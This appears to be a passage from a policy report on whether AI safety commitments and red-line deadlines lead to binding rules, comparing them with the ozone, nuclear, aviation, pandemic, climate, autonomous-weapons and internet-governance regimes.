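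Laws in turn influenced companies' frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found that five leading companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. An assessor who credits Seoul with all the improvement since 2024 would therefore overstate its effect.

The laws supply what the Seoul commitments lacked, including deadlines for reporting incidents. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the RAISE Act requires them to do so within 72 hours. OpenAI has no written policy that requires it to notify an outside body of serious incidents, according to its answers to the institute's survey.

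### A deadline set by outsiders

In September 2025 scientists, former heads of state and other public figures published the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. They wanted the red lines to be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", and to build on existing frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments.

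As of early December 2026, no government process had met this demand. The Geneva session, the New Delhi summit and the September agreement between China and the United States produced no agreed prohibition, and Britain is not seeking its compact on human control until 2027. The closest match may be the EU's AI Act, which bans certain uses of AI, such as social scoring, and enforces the bans with fines. But the EU adopted those bans before the Call, and they apply only to its own market.

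No government had accepted the deadline, so missing it should not be recorded as a broken promise. The Call is a demand addressed to governments in general. The UN Secretary-General, who set his own one-year target in November 2026, cannot bind governments to a date either. An outside deadline is still a useful test, because governments cannot lower the standard afterwards, as they could with a deadline they had written themselves.

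The table applies the six questions to the Call, the two Seoul promises and SB 53.

| Question | Companies in Seoul | Ministers in Seoul | Global Call for AI Red Lines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who? | 16 named companies | 27 countries and the EU, jointly | Governments in general | Large frontier developers |
| Does what? | Publish a safety framework | Try to develop proposals on thresholds | Agree on enforceable red lines | Publish a framework and comply with it |
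| By when? | The Paris summit, February 2025 | The Paris summit, February 2025 | End of 2026 | In force since January 2026 |
| Shown by what? | A public document | Not stated | The text of an agreement | A public document and incident reports |
| Checked by whom? | Nobody appointed | Nobody appointed | Nobody appointed | State officials |
| If missed? | No penalty | No penalty | No penalty | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
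| Result by late 2026 | Ten of 16 published around the deadline, six of them in full | No agreed thresholds | No agreement | Frameworks now a legal duty |

### Whether dates and reviews change behaviour

The G7 has a longer record than the AI summits. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto selects promises from each summit and scores every member on each one. A member gets +1 for keeping a promise, 0 for partial progress, and −1 for doing nothing or doing the opposite. If five of eight members keep a promise, two make some progress and one fails, the average is (5 − 1) ÷ 8, or +0.5. The group converts this to a percentage by adding 1 and halving the result, which gives 75%.

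These scores have the weakness Downs and colleagues identified, because a government can earn +1 for something it was already doing. The middle category is also wide, so a government that has drafted a law and one that is a week from passing it may both receive 0.

John Kirton, the group's director, and two colleagues studied compliance with health promises leaders made between 1996 and 2006. They recommended that leaders define such promises better and set a one-year deadline for keeping them. The advice is sensible, but we can't tell from past compliance whether dates cause governments to act. Leaders may attach dates mainly to promises they already expect to keep, and a one-year promise is easier to score at the next summit than a ten-year one.

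Experiments avoid that problem, because the researchers decide who faces a review. Barrett and Dannenberg, whose earlier games showed how uncertainty about a danger point undermines cooperation, published one in 2016 on "pledge and review", the approach of the Paris climate agreement. Countries choose their own targets and then examine one another's progress. Players in the experiment again set a group target and made pledges before contributing, but only some groups faced a review. The review led players to set higher targets and pledge more, but it had little effect on what they contributed.

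If states behave the same way, a review without penalties could make a forum look more successful by improving declarations without changing behaviour. However, a laboratory review is brief, and the players did not have to face voters, customers or investors afterwards. Companies may care more about being reviewed. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's index was already affecting companies' internal discussions. He pointed out that more than half of the companies had answered the latest survey, after little interest at first. But Tegmark was describing his own organisation's work, and four of the companies that answered had weakened their pause pledges despite the scrutiny.

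Velasco and colleagues are more positive about dates. They think holding the summits regularly was essential for turning early discussions into firm commitments, because hosts in Seoul could ask companies to present their frameworks at the next meeting. The burst of publications just before the Paris summit supports their view, as evidence that a date can get companies to publish, which is much easier than getting them to hold back a profitable model.

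### Whether early deadlines produce weak promises

Critics argue that early deadlines lead participants to promise only what they can already do. Methods for measuring dangerous capabilities are still immature, so a company forced to name a threshold quickly may choose a meaningless one. Pressure can also drive participants away, as Dennis and colleagues warned before the Paris summit.

The Seoul record partly supports this argument. Three companies had already done most of what they promised, one met the deadline with a draft, and many of the rest wrote thresholds that nobody could measure.

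But a shortage of time does not explain all of the weakness. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, which covers matters such as audits and who has the power to stop a release. Copying the best practice there would score 75%, while the median company scored 20%. Banks and airlines have done these things for decades, and an AI company could adopt them within a year. Stelling and colleagues suggest that most companies had not tried to adopt them.

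In analysing and evaluating risk, even the best combination would score only 39%. Here the critics have a stronger case, because reliable methods may not exist yet. A reasonable response is to set different dates for different tasks. Companies could appoint an auditor within six months and publish provisional thresholds within a year, with a fixed date for revising them as the science improves. Leaving out the date does not seem to produce stronger promises. The Seoul ministers committed to almost nothing by their deadline, and they did not use that freedom to agree on something more ambitious.

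Penalties give companies a reason to keep their commitments vague. Under SB 53, a company can be liable for violating its own framework, so promising to stop training at a precise threshold carries a legal risk that a looser policy avoids. Regulators can counter this by setting minimum standards for what frameworks contain. The European code partly does this by requiring signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. Signatories still choose the levels themselves, so the code does not replace the common thresholds that ministers set out to find in Seoul.

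## How bodies on ozone, nuclear energy, aviation and health reached binding rules

Voluntary promises on AI have so far produced no international limits, but in other fields governments have moved from weak agreements to binding rules. The ozone layer is the best-documented case. In 1985 governments signed a treaty that required almost nothing of them, and by 1990 they had agreed to eliminate an entire class of industrial chemicals.

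### Ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland published the hypothesis that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would drift into the stratosphere, release chlorine and destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. CFCs were the gases in many refrigerators, foams and spray cans. Nobody had yet observed any ozone loss, but many American consumers stopped buying CFC spray cans, and the United States banned most of them in 1978.

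Negotiations led to a conference in Vienna in March 1985. The UN Environment Programme's record of the conference, *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985), lists 36 participating states, fewer than a quarter of the number that sent delegations to the AI Dialogue in Geneva. They included the United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and the main producer countries in Western Europe. China attended only as an observer, as did European chemical and aerosol manufacturers and the International Chamber of Commerce, which 40 years later asked for non-binding outcomes from the AI Dialogue.

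The convention had very little depth and set no target or date. In *Article 2* (Ozone Secretariat), states promised to take "appropriate measures" according to their means and capabilities. They had to control activities only "should it be found" that these damaged the ozone layer or were likely to.

Delegates had hoped to finish a separate protocol on CFCs but could not agree on one. Each side proposed a rule that would require little change from it. The United States and its allies wanted everyone to ban CFCs in spray cans, as they had mostly done already. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which its factories had not yet reached.

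But in a resolution attached to the convention, they asked the head of UNEP to convene a working group on the protocol and authorised a conference to adopt it, "if possible in 1987". They also asked governments to sponsor a workshop on the costs and effects of different controls. The resolution was voluntary, but unlike the convention, it specified an actor, a task and a date.

Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, the "ozone hole". The discovery added to the pressure to act, although researchers had not yet proved that CFCs caused the hole when governments met in Montreal. Industry's position was also changing. DuPont, the largest producer, said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

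Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, a year before the Vienna Convention entered into force. Parties had to freeze their CFC consumption at the 1986 level from mid-1989, cut it by 20% from mid-1993 and halve it from mid-1998. Developing countries with low consumption got ten extra years. The protocol needed ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption. It took effect on 1 January 1989, 15 years after the first scientific paper linking CFCs to ozone loss.

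Parties also had to restrict trade in CFCs with countries outside the protocol. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country gains 4 points by staying outside and keeping its CFCs, but loses 10 points multiplied by the share of world trade that the parties control. If that share is 20%, the country loses only 2 points and stays out. Above 40%, it does better to join, and its joining increases the loss for the next country that stays out. Under the two-thirds rule, the restrictions would start only when the parties already controlled much of the market.

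China and India still wanted help with the cost of replacing CFCs. In London in 1990, parties agreed to phase out CFCs completely and to create a fund for developing countries, according to the timeline in the Multilateral Fund's *The challenge*. China joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. The Ozone Secretariat's *Facts and figures on ozone protection* reports that contributions to the fund had reached nearly $5.1 billion by May 2023.

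Most treaties change only for the states that ratify an amendment. The Montreal Protocol has a quicker procedure, called an adjustment, for chemicals already on its list. If consensus fails, a large enough majority can bring a deadline forward, and the change binds every party about six months later. The parties used adjustments to move richer countries' deadline for phasing out CFCs from 2000 to 1996. Adding new chemicals still takes an amendment. The parties added hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which had replaced some CFCs, in 1992, and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which warm the climate but do not destroy ozone, in 2016. A scientific assessment every four years gives the parties evidence to act on.

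The Vienna Convention led to strong rules because governments used it to keep talking while the evidence improved and companies looked for substitutes. They then wrote a protocol that gave other countries a reason to join and members an easy way to tighten the rules. Some of this was luck, since nobody in Vienna could have planned the discovery of the ozone hole.

### What the ozone rules achieved

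By 2011 the parties had cut their consumption of ozone-depleting substances by about 98%, and most had met most of their targets well ahead of schedule, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Success in the making* (2012). In November 2026 the Secretariat put the phase-out at 99.5%.

The Oslo-Potsdam formula gives an unusually clear result here. If a complete phase-out is the best possible result and companies would have cut their use by half without any treaty, the score is (99.5 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50), or 0.99. Even if they would have cut it by 90%, the score is 0.95. The estimated baseline mattered a great deal in the acid-rain case, but it hardly matters here because the actual result is so close to the best possible one. The calculation slightly overstates the protocol's success, because it ignores how quickly the cuts came.

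The atmosphere recovers much more slowly because the chemicals last for decades. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's weather agency, WMO, reports that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since around 2000, relative to levels before the hole. If current policies continue, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

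The size of the ozone hole in a single year is not a reliable measure of whether the protocol has succeeded. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, but NOAA (2026), the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere, attributes its size to unusual weather. A scientist quoted in the same announcement estimates that the hole could have been one to two million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000.

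The parties also left a gap by exempting ozone-depleting substances that factories use as raw materials for other chemicals, assuming that only about 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of these emissions in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*. Scientific Frontline's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* (2026) puts the delay in the ozone layer's recovery at roughly seven years.

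### Nuclear energy

US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. Countries would get help with civilian nuclear technology and, in return, accept checks that they were not using it for weapons. Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, worked on the statute, and 81 approved it in October 1956. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) came into being on 29 July 1957.

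The statute allowed for inspectors, but a country that built its reactors without the agency's help did not have to admit them. The first detailed inspection rules, in 1961, covered only small reactors, and the Soviet Union was hostile to inspections until about 1963. The Non-Proliferation Treaty finally required its members without nuclear weapons to open all their civilian nuclear material to inspection when it took effect in 1970, 17 years after Eisenhower's speech.

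Even then, inspectors mainly checked what governments declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had secretly been working on nuclear weapons, partly at a site they had visited regularly. In 1997, governments agreed on a model for wider inspections, but each state decides whether to accept it.

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. In 1963, President Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. His guess is a poor baseline, and inspections explain at most part of the difference. Many countries also held back because an ally protected them or the weapons cost too much.

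### Aviation

Civil aviation got binding rules faster, partly because governments left out what they could not settle. At a conference in Chicago in late 1944, the United States wanted airlines to compete freely for international routes, while Britain wanted an international body to allocate them. The governments left most of that dispute to later deals between pairs of countries. On 7 December, after five weeks of talks, 52 states signed a convention that dealt mainly with airspace, safety and technical matters. It took effect in 1947, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) adopted its first technical standards in 1948.

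The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard takes effect unless a majority of member states object. A state that does not follow it has to notify ICAO of the difference. Other states need to recognise that state's aircraft and crew certificates only if the certificates meet ICAO's minimum standards, so a country that ignores the standards risks its airlines' access to foreign airports.

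Systematic checking came much later. The United States began assessing other countries' aviation regulators in 1992. ICAO started voluntary audits in 1996 and made them compulsory in 1999, 55 years after the Chicago Convention.

Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and a colleague calculated that flying killed about one passenger per 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–22. Aircraft and navigation also improved greatly, and airlines had their own reasons to avoid crashes, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO).

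### Pandemics

The World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement is not yet binding. WHO's members began work on it in December 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and set a deadline of May 2024. They adopted it a year late, on 20 May 2025. The United States had left the talks in January 2025.

The agreement is legally binding in form, but it cannot enter into force until states finish an annex on sharing pathogens and 60 of them then ratify the agreement. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and get fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them.

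Negotiators disagree about what each side must provide and when. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two rival models, a "federated" one from the African countries and a "hybrid" one from the European Union. Under the federated model, materials and data would stay with countries or regions, and a manufacturer would have to accept terms for access and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before using them (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Both models include binding contracts, but they differ on who holds the data and when a company starts to owe something in return. Algeria, speaking for the African group, objected to "access by design and benefit by convenience".

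On 22 May 2026, WHO member states gave themselves another year to finish the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), so there is no result to measure yet. Some delegations saw no reason to rush at the September round, according to Ramakrishnan (*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). After two more weeks of talks in November, a co-chair reported considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) repeats the target of May 2027.

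The negotiators in Chicago also postponed their hardest dispute, which was over routes, but airlines could follow safety rules without a global deal on it. The Pandemic Agreement, by contrast, cannot take effect without its annex. When a forum puts off a difficult question, an assessor should ask whether the rest of the agreement works without an answer.

WHO's members had more success revising existing rules. In June 2024 they amended the International Health Regulations, which cover matters such as reporting outbreaks, and the changes took effect for most countries in September 2025.

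### Early signs at the first meeting

An observer in Vienna could not have known about the trade restrictions or the fund, because governments had not yet agreed on them. But other signs were already visible, and the table compares four of them across the meetings where governments founded each system or began to negotiate it.

| Sign | Ozone: Vienna, 1985 | Nuclear: New York, 1956 | Aviation: Chicago, 1944 | Pandemics: Geneva, 2021 |
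|---|---|---|---|---|
| The states that mattered most took part | Yes | Yes | Mostly; the Soviet Union stayed away | Yes, but the United States left in 2025 |
| Governments set a date for the next text | Yes, 1987 if possible | No date for inspection rules | Draft technical standards already existed | Yes, May 2024 |
| Some states already applied similar rules | Yes, bans on spray cans | Yes, American supply deals with inspections | Yes, national safety rules | Only in part |
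| Members would gain something that outsiders lacked | Not yet | Nuclear technology | Recognition of their certificates | Still in dispute |

A deadline for the next text is encouraging but clearly not enough, since the pandemic negotiators missed theirs. Existing national rules seem to be a better sign. A government that has already imposed costs on its own companies has a reason to push for an international rule, because it wants foreign competitors to bear the same costs. After 1978, American chemical companies faced restrictions that many of their European rivals did not. Similarly, an AI developer that must publish a safety framework in California may prefer that its competitors abroad had to do the same.

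The Soviet Union's absence from the Chicago aviation conference did not ruin the convention, because other countries could fly safely without Soviet participation. A major AI power's absence from an AI agreement would do more damage, since a dangerous model could cause harm far outside the country that built it.

Observers should also look for unfinished drafts of rules and studies of what those rules would cost. Delegates left the ozone talks in Vienna with a partly negotiated protocol and plans for a workshop on the costs of different controls. A forum that produces only a list of themes is further from binding rules, even if its speakers sound more alarmed.

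### How AI compares

| Feature | Ozone | Nuclear energy | Aviation | Pandemics | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | A few chemical companies | A few supplier countries | Few aircraft makers, many airlines | Few vaccine makers; pathogens can emerge anywhere | A few developers and even fewer chip makers |
| Substitutes | Available within years | Other sources of power | Not needed, because safe aircraft can still fly | None for the pathogen samples | Safer models for some uses; none for the most capable |
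| Checking | Air samples reveal emissions | Inspectors measure material | Auditors and accident investigators | States can hide outbreaks | Data centres are visible; a model's abilities are not |
| Pace of change | Slow | Slow | Moderate | Fast outbreaks | Very fast |

The most encouraging similarity is the small number of producers. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) estimates that governments could concentrate on 5 to 10 of the world's biggest companies. International controls on nuclear exports cover goods that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. But once a developer releases a model for download or a thief steals it, anyone can copy it without needing a chip factory.

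Finding substitutes is a much bigger problem for AI than it was for ozone. A refrigerator works about as well without CFCs, so buyers gave up very little. An AI developer may be able to remove a model's knowledge of biological weapons without losing many customers, but it cannot as easily remove the ability to plan and act independently, because customers pay for that. Rules on testing are more like aviation rules, which let companies keep selling a product if they make it safe enough. An agreement not to build some kinds of AI would be closer to nuclear non-proliferation, which took longer and still has gaps.

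Compliance with the ozone rules was also unusually easy to verify, because scientists can measure the total amount of a chemical in the air whether or not governments report honestly. In 2018 researchers found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and within a year another team had traced much of the increase to eastern China. Even so, at their meeting in November 2026, the protocol's members discussed a continuing gap between reported and observed emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, and failed to agree on new monitoring stations, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

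Air samples cannot reveal what a company is training, so Belfield suggests monitoring the hardware. Inspectors could visit data centres, or send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, which would fail to respond in time if they were being used for a secret training run. His plan depends on the most capable models continuing to need enormous amounts of computing power. He accepts that the case for it becomes much weaker if developers find more efficient methods or spread the training over many sites.

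Belfield also proposes a counterpart to Montreal's trade restrictions, under which only countries with certified AI regulation could import the most advanced chips. This would give most countries a strong reason to join. It would do less to restrain the United States, whose companies design most of those chips, or China, which is building up its own supply. This was less of a problem for the Montreal Protocol because the largest producers had already accepted its limits when the trade restrictions began.

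CFCs did not change between 1974 and 1987, so the negotiators' 13 years of work did not go out of date. AI changes much faster. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, with 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-2 four years earlier. An AI agreement that took as long as the ozone or nuclear rules could easily regulate systems that nobody used any more. A quick way to update the rules, such as the Montreal Protocol's adjustments or ICAO's votes on standards, is therefore more important for AI than it was for ozone or aviation. The pace of AI also leaves less time for a first meeting that only prepares for the next one.

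### Why successful cases can mislead

People still study the Vienna Convention because the Montreal Protocol followed it. If governments had never finished the protocol, few people would remember the convention or search its resolutions for promising signs. These cases can show that a weak start need not end in failure, but not how often weak starts fail.

In 1946, seven years before Eisenhower's speech, the United States proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear activities, with strong powers of inspection and penalties that no state could veto. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. An observer who judged only by the ambition of the text would have preferred it to the much weaker IAEA.

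The same problem affects the early signs. An assessor needs to know how common a sign is among failures before giving it much weight. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 forums start with a weak text and 10 eventually produce strong rules, and that 9 of those 10 had set a date for the next text. If 60 of the 90 failures had also set a date, then only 9 of the 69 forums with a date succeeded, or 13%, barely better than the 10% for all forums. If only 10 of the failures had set one, the figure would be 9 out of 19, or 47%. Assessors therefore need to look at talks that ran for years without producing binding rules, such as those on autonomous weapons.

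## What long-running talks on climate, autonomous weapons and the internet achieved

Governments have discussed climate change in a UN panel since 1988, internet policy at a yearly UN forum since 2006, and autonomous weapons since 2014. Only the climate talks have produced binding limits.

Stalling is hard to recognise from outside, because diplomats who want to prevent a rule ask for another meeting just as those still working one out do. But an observer can compare each negotiating text with the previous one to see whether it settles anything new, and can check whether the reluctant governments have said what evidence or wording would satisfy them. If nothing would, more discussion is unlikely to persuade them.

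### Climate

In 1988 the UN's environment and weather agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which scientists assess published research for governments. The panel issued its first report in 1990, and governments signed the UN climate convention in 1992. Richer countries accepted a non-binding goal of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. Their binding duties were mostly procedural, such as publishing emissions figures.

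The convention also required its members to review, at their first conference, whether these promises were adequate. In Berlin in 1995, they decided the promises were inadequate and agreed to negotiate numerical limits on richer countries' emissions by 1997. They met the deadline with the Kyoto Protocol, which required richer countries to cut their emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels in 2008–12. An observer in Berlin could have seen that the talks were making progress, because governments had agreed that voluntary aims were not enough.

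Governments had agreed in Berlin that developing countries would get no new emissions limits. In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate gave a clear warning by voting 95 to 0 against any treaty with that exemption. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which took effect only in 2005.

The Kyoto Protocol probably changed countries' behaviour somewhat. The economists Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated in 2012 that countries with Kyoto targets emitted about 7% less at home than they otherwise would have. But they also imported more goods whose production caused emissions elsewhere, so their total carbon footprint did not fall. Canada withdrew when it was about to miss its target. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than half between 1990 and 2015.

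Members of the UN climate convention decide by consensus because they have never agreed on a voting rule. At the Copenhagen conference in 2009, a handful of countries objected to an accord that the largest emitters had drafted, so the conference could only "take note" of it. A year later in Cancún, the Mexican chair declared consensus over Bolivia's objection, which she could hardly have done if the United States or China had objected.

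In Durban in 2011, governments gave themselves until 2015 to write an agreement "with legal force" that would apply to every country. Under the resulting Paris Agreement, each country chooses its own target and must submit a new one every five years, but is not legally required to meet it. Almost every country joined, though the United States left for a second time in January 2026.

### How much credit the climate talks deserve

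The Climate Action Tracker, a research project that analyses national policies, calculated in late 2015 that the world would warm by about 3.6°C by 2100 under existing policies. By November 2025 its estimate had fallen to 2.6°C, slightly below the 2.7°C it had expected if governments kept the pledges they brought to Paris. The UN Environment Programme's estimates that month were 2.8°C under current policies and 2.3–2.5°C if governments kept all their pledges. It put the figure at the time of the Paris conference at 3–3.5°C. These projections depend partly on policies that a later government could reverse.

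Cheaper clean energy explains much of the improvement. The price of solar panels fell by roughly 90% during the 2010s, after Germany had subsidised them for years and Chinese manufacturers had expanded production. Both efforts began before the Paris conference. But the talks contributed to some early climate policies. The European Union launched its carbon market in 2005 partly to meet its Kyoto target. An assessor who treats all policies from before 2015 as part of the baseline will therefore give the talks too little credit.

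The Oslo-Potsdam score depends heavily on how much warming would have been projected without the talks. Suppose the actual projection is 2.6°C and the best possible agreement would have lowered it to 1.6°C. If the projection would have stayed at 3.6°C without the talks, they achieved 1.0°C of a possible 2.0°C reduction, a score of 0.50. If cheap solar power and national policies would have lowered it to 3.1°C anyway, the score is 0.33. If they would have lowered it to 2.8°C, the score is 0.17. Nobody knows which baseline is right, but 0.50 is probably too high because it attributes none of the reduction to cheaper solar power.

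### Why governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line

IPCC scientists write reports that can run to thousands of pages, with a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates then approve the summary sentence by sentence, by consensus, usually over about a week. The scientists are in the room and can reject wording that contradicts the full report. Governments accept the full report without editing it.

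A government that has approved a finding word by word cannot easily dismiss it in the next negotiation. In Madrid in 1995, delegates from the oil exporters Saudi Arabia and Kuwait objected to a sentence linking human activity to climate change. After long argument, the meeting approved the statement that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate". Eight months later, the United States endorsed the panel's findings and backed binding targets.

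Requiring governments to approve IPCC summaries causes delay and removes content. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the IPCC's 2014 chapter on international cooperation, complained that governments had removed about three quarters of the text on that subject from the summary. The material remained in the full report, which far fewer officials read. Approval also does not guarantee support. Governments approved a report on 1.5°C of warming in October 2018, but two months later the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" it at the yearly climate conference.

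An approved summary can reach level 3 on the scale for recognising catastrophic risk because governments have agreed its wording. The UN's Scientific Panel on AI does not have to submit its reports to this procedure, so it can publish faster and more bluntly, but no government is committed to its findings. As a compromise, governments could approve a single page of key findings each year and leave the rest to the scientists.

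### Autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, including a 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind. In 2014, its members began informal talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. They later moved the talks to a formal group of government experts.

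By May 2023, after almost ten years, the group had produced "a structure of non-binding prohibitions and limitations", according to *Autonomous weapons* (2023) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war. That year, the ICRC's president and the UN Secretary-General called for specific bans and restrictions by 2026 (Al-Monitor, 2026).

Member states instead told the experts to "consider and formulate", by consensus, possible elements of an instrument, and left open whether it would be binding. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), the Dutch chair drafted a text and revised it from session to session, and in September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that it was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 countries supported that view. In September 2026,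 128 countries agreed on a text defining autonomous weapons, which New Vision's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Some countries were already using weapons that can select targets.

The next decision fell to the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. The UN and the ICRC had said that it offered "the clearest path available" to binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording through the final days:

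- Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. A dozen states wanted to finish within one year.
- By Thursday evening, the main parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. One alternative replaced "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", the verbs of the 2023 mandate.
- On Friday afternoon, delegates saw a "framework protocol" that would mostly restate existing law and add new rules only "where appropriate".
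- At about two on Saturday morning, the text was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

Russia had reportedly objected to both the verb and the prohibitions. Løvold clearly sympathises with the treaty's supporters, but other reports agree on the result. The experts have until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will then decide whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law was enough. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

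Under consensus, a few objectors can block a text even when most members are flexible. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the CCW's 128 parties has a 1% chance of objecting to a text, independently of the others. The chance that nobody objects is 0.99^128, or about 28%. If each has a 2% chance of objecting, it falls below 8%. Under a two-thirds rule, the text would pass almost every time. Real governments do not decide independently, and small ones often give way rather than object alone, so consensus mainly protects states that can withstand isolation.

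### What the General Assembly votes added

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons also took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto and more than 60 countries outside the CCW can vote. The figures come from the General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), the United Nations record for 2024 and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* for 2025. Arab News' *U.N. General Assembly adopts 1st resolution on autonomous weapons* (2023) names the four opponents in the first vote.

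| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | States against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

In autumn 2026, 163 states voted at the committee stage for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

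None of these resolutions restricts a weapon. In 2024 the Assembly called informal talks in New York for the following year because the talks in Geneva were moving so slowly, and it opened them to non-governmental organisations as well as states (Klare, 2024, *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*). The votes were more useful for showing which states were holding up progress. In 2025, 93% of the states that cast a vote or abstained were in favour, so nobody could blame the lack of a treaty on general uncertainty about whether rules were needed. The votes also recorded a change that speeches might have hidden: the United States supported the resolution in 2023 and opposed it two years later, while China abstained.

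Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the review conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Switzerland was judging a meeting it had led, but its view has some merit. The outcome includes a date, and "elaborate an instrument" goes further than "formulate a set of elements". Leaving the legal form open need not prevent an agreement, since the Durban mandate of 2011 also left some room on form and led to the Paris Agreement.

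Durban and Geneva differed mainly in what the reluctant states had accepted. In Durban, all the large emitters agreed in advance that the result would have legal force of some kind. In Geneva, Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and a better draft would not answer its argument that existing law is enough. Much of this was visible by the previous review conference in December 2021, when a large group of states already wanted a treaty and a few military powers, including Russia, refused to start negotiating one. The Geneva discussions helped the willing states agree on definitions and a draft, but did not move the states with a veto. An assessor should record those two results separately.

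States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could now negotiate one outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), as happened with landmines. After parties to the CCW agreed to only weak limits on landmines in 1996, Canada invited governments that wanted a ban to negotiate one separately, and they adopted a treaty in September 1997. The United States, Russia and China have never joined it. By late 2025, several countries in the treaty intended to withdraw, according to the United Nations.

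### The Internet Governance Forum

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) grew out of a dispute over who should control the internet's system of names and addresses, which the United States oversaw. At a UN summit in Tunis in 2005, countries including China and Brazil wanted governments to share control, but the United States refused. Governments put off the decision and agreed to hold a yearly meeting, open to companies, engineers and campaigners, with no power to negotiate or supervise anything. The forum first met in Athens in 2006. It may make recommendations "where appropriate" but has rarely done so.

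Defenders of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) credit it with what people did after meeting there. More than 170 countries, regions and youth groups have started their own forums, and officials from poorer countries have met engineers they could later ask for help. Defenders often cite the spread of internet exchange points, where local networks connect directly so that a message between two offices in the same city need not travel through Europe. In Kenya, the share of internet traffic exchanged locally rose from about 30% in 2012 to 70% in 2020, according to the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation that promotes such exchanges. But Kenyan companies opened their exchange point years before the IGF existed, so the forum explains at most some of the later growth.

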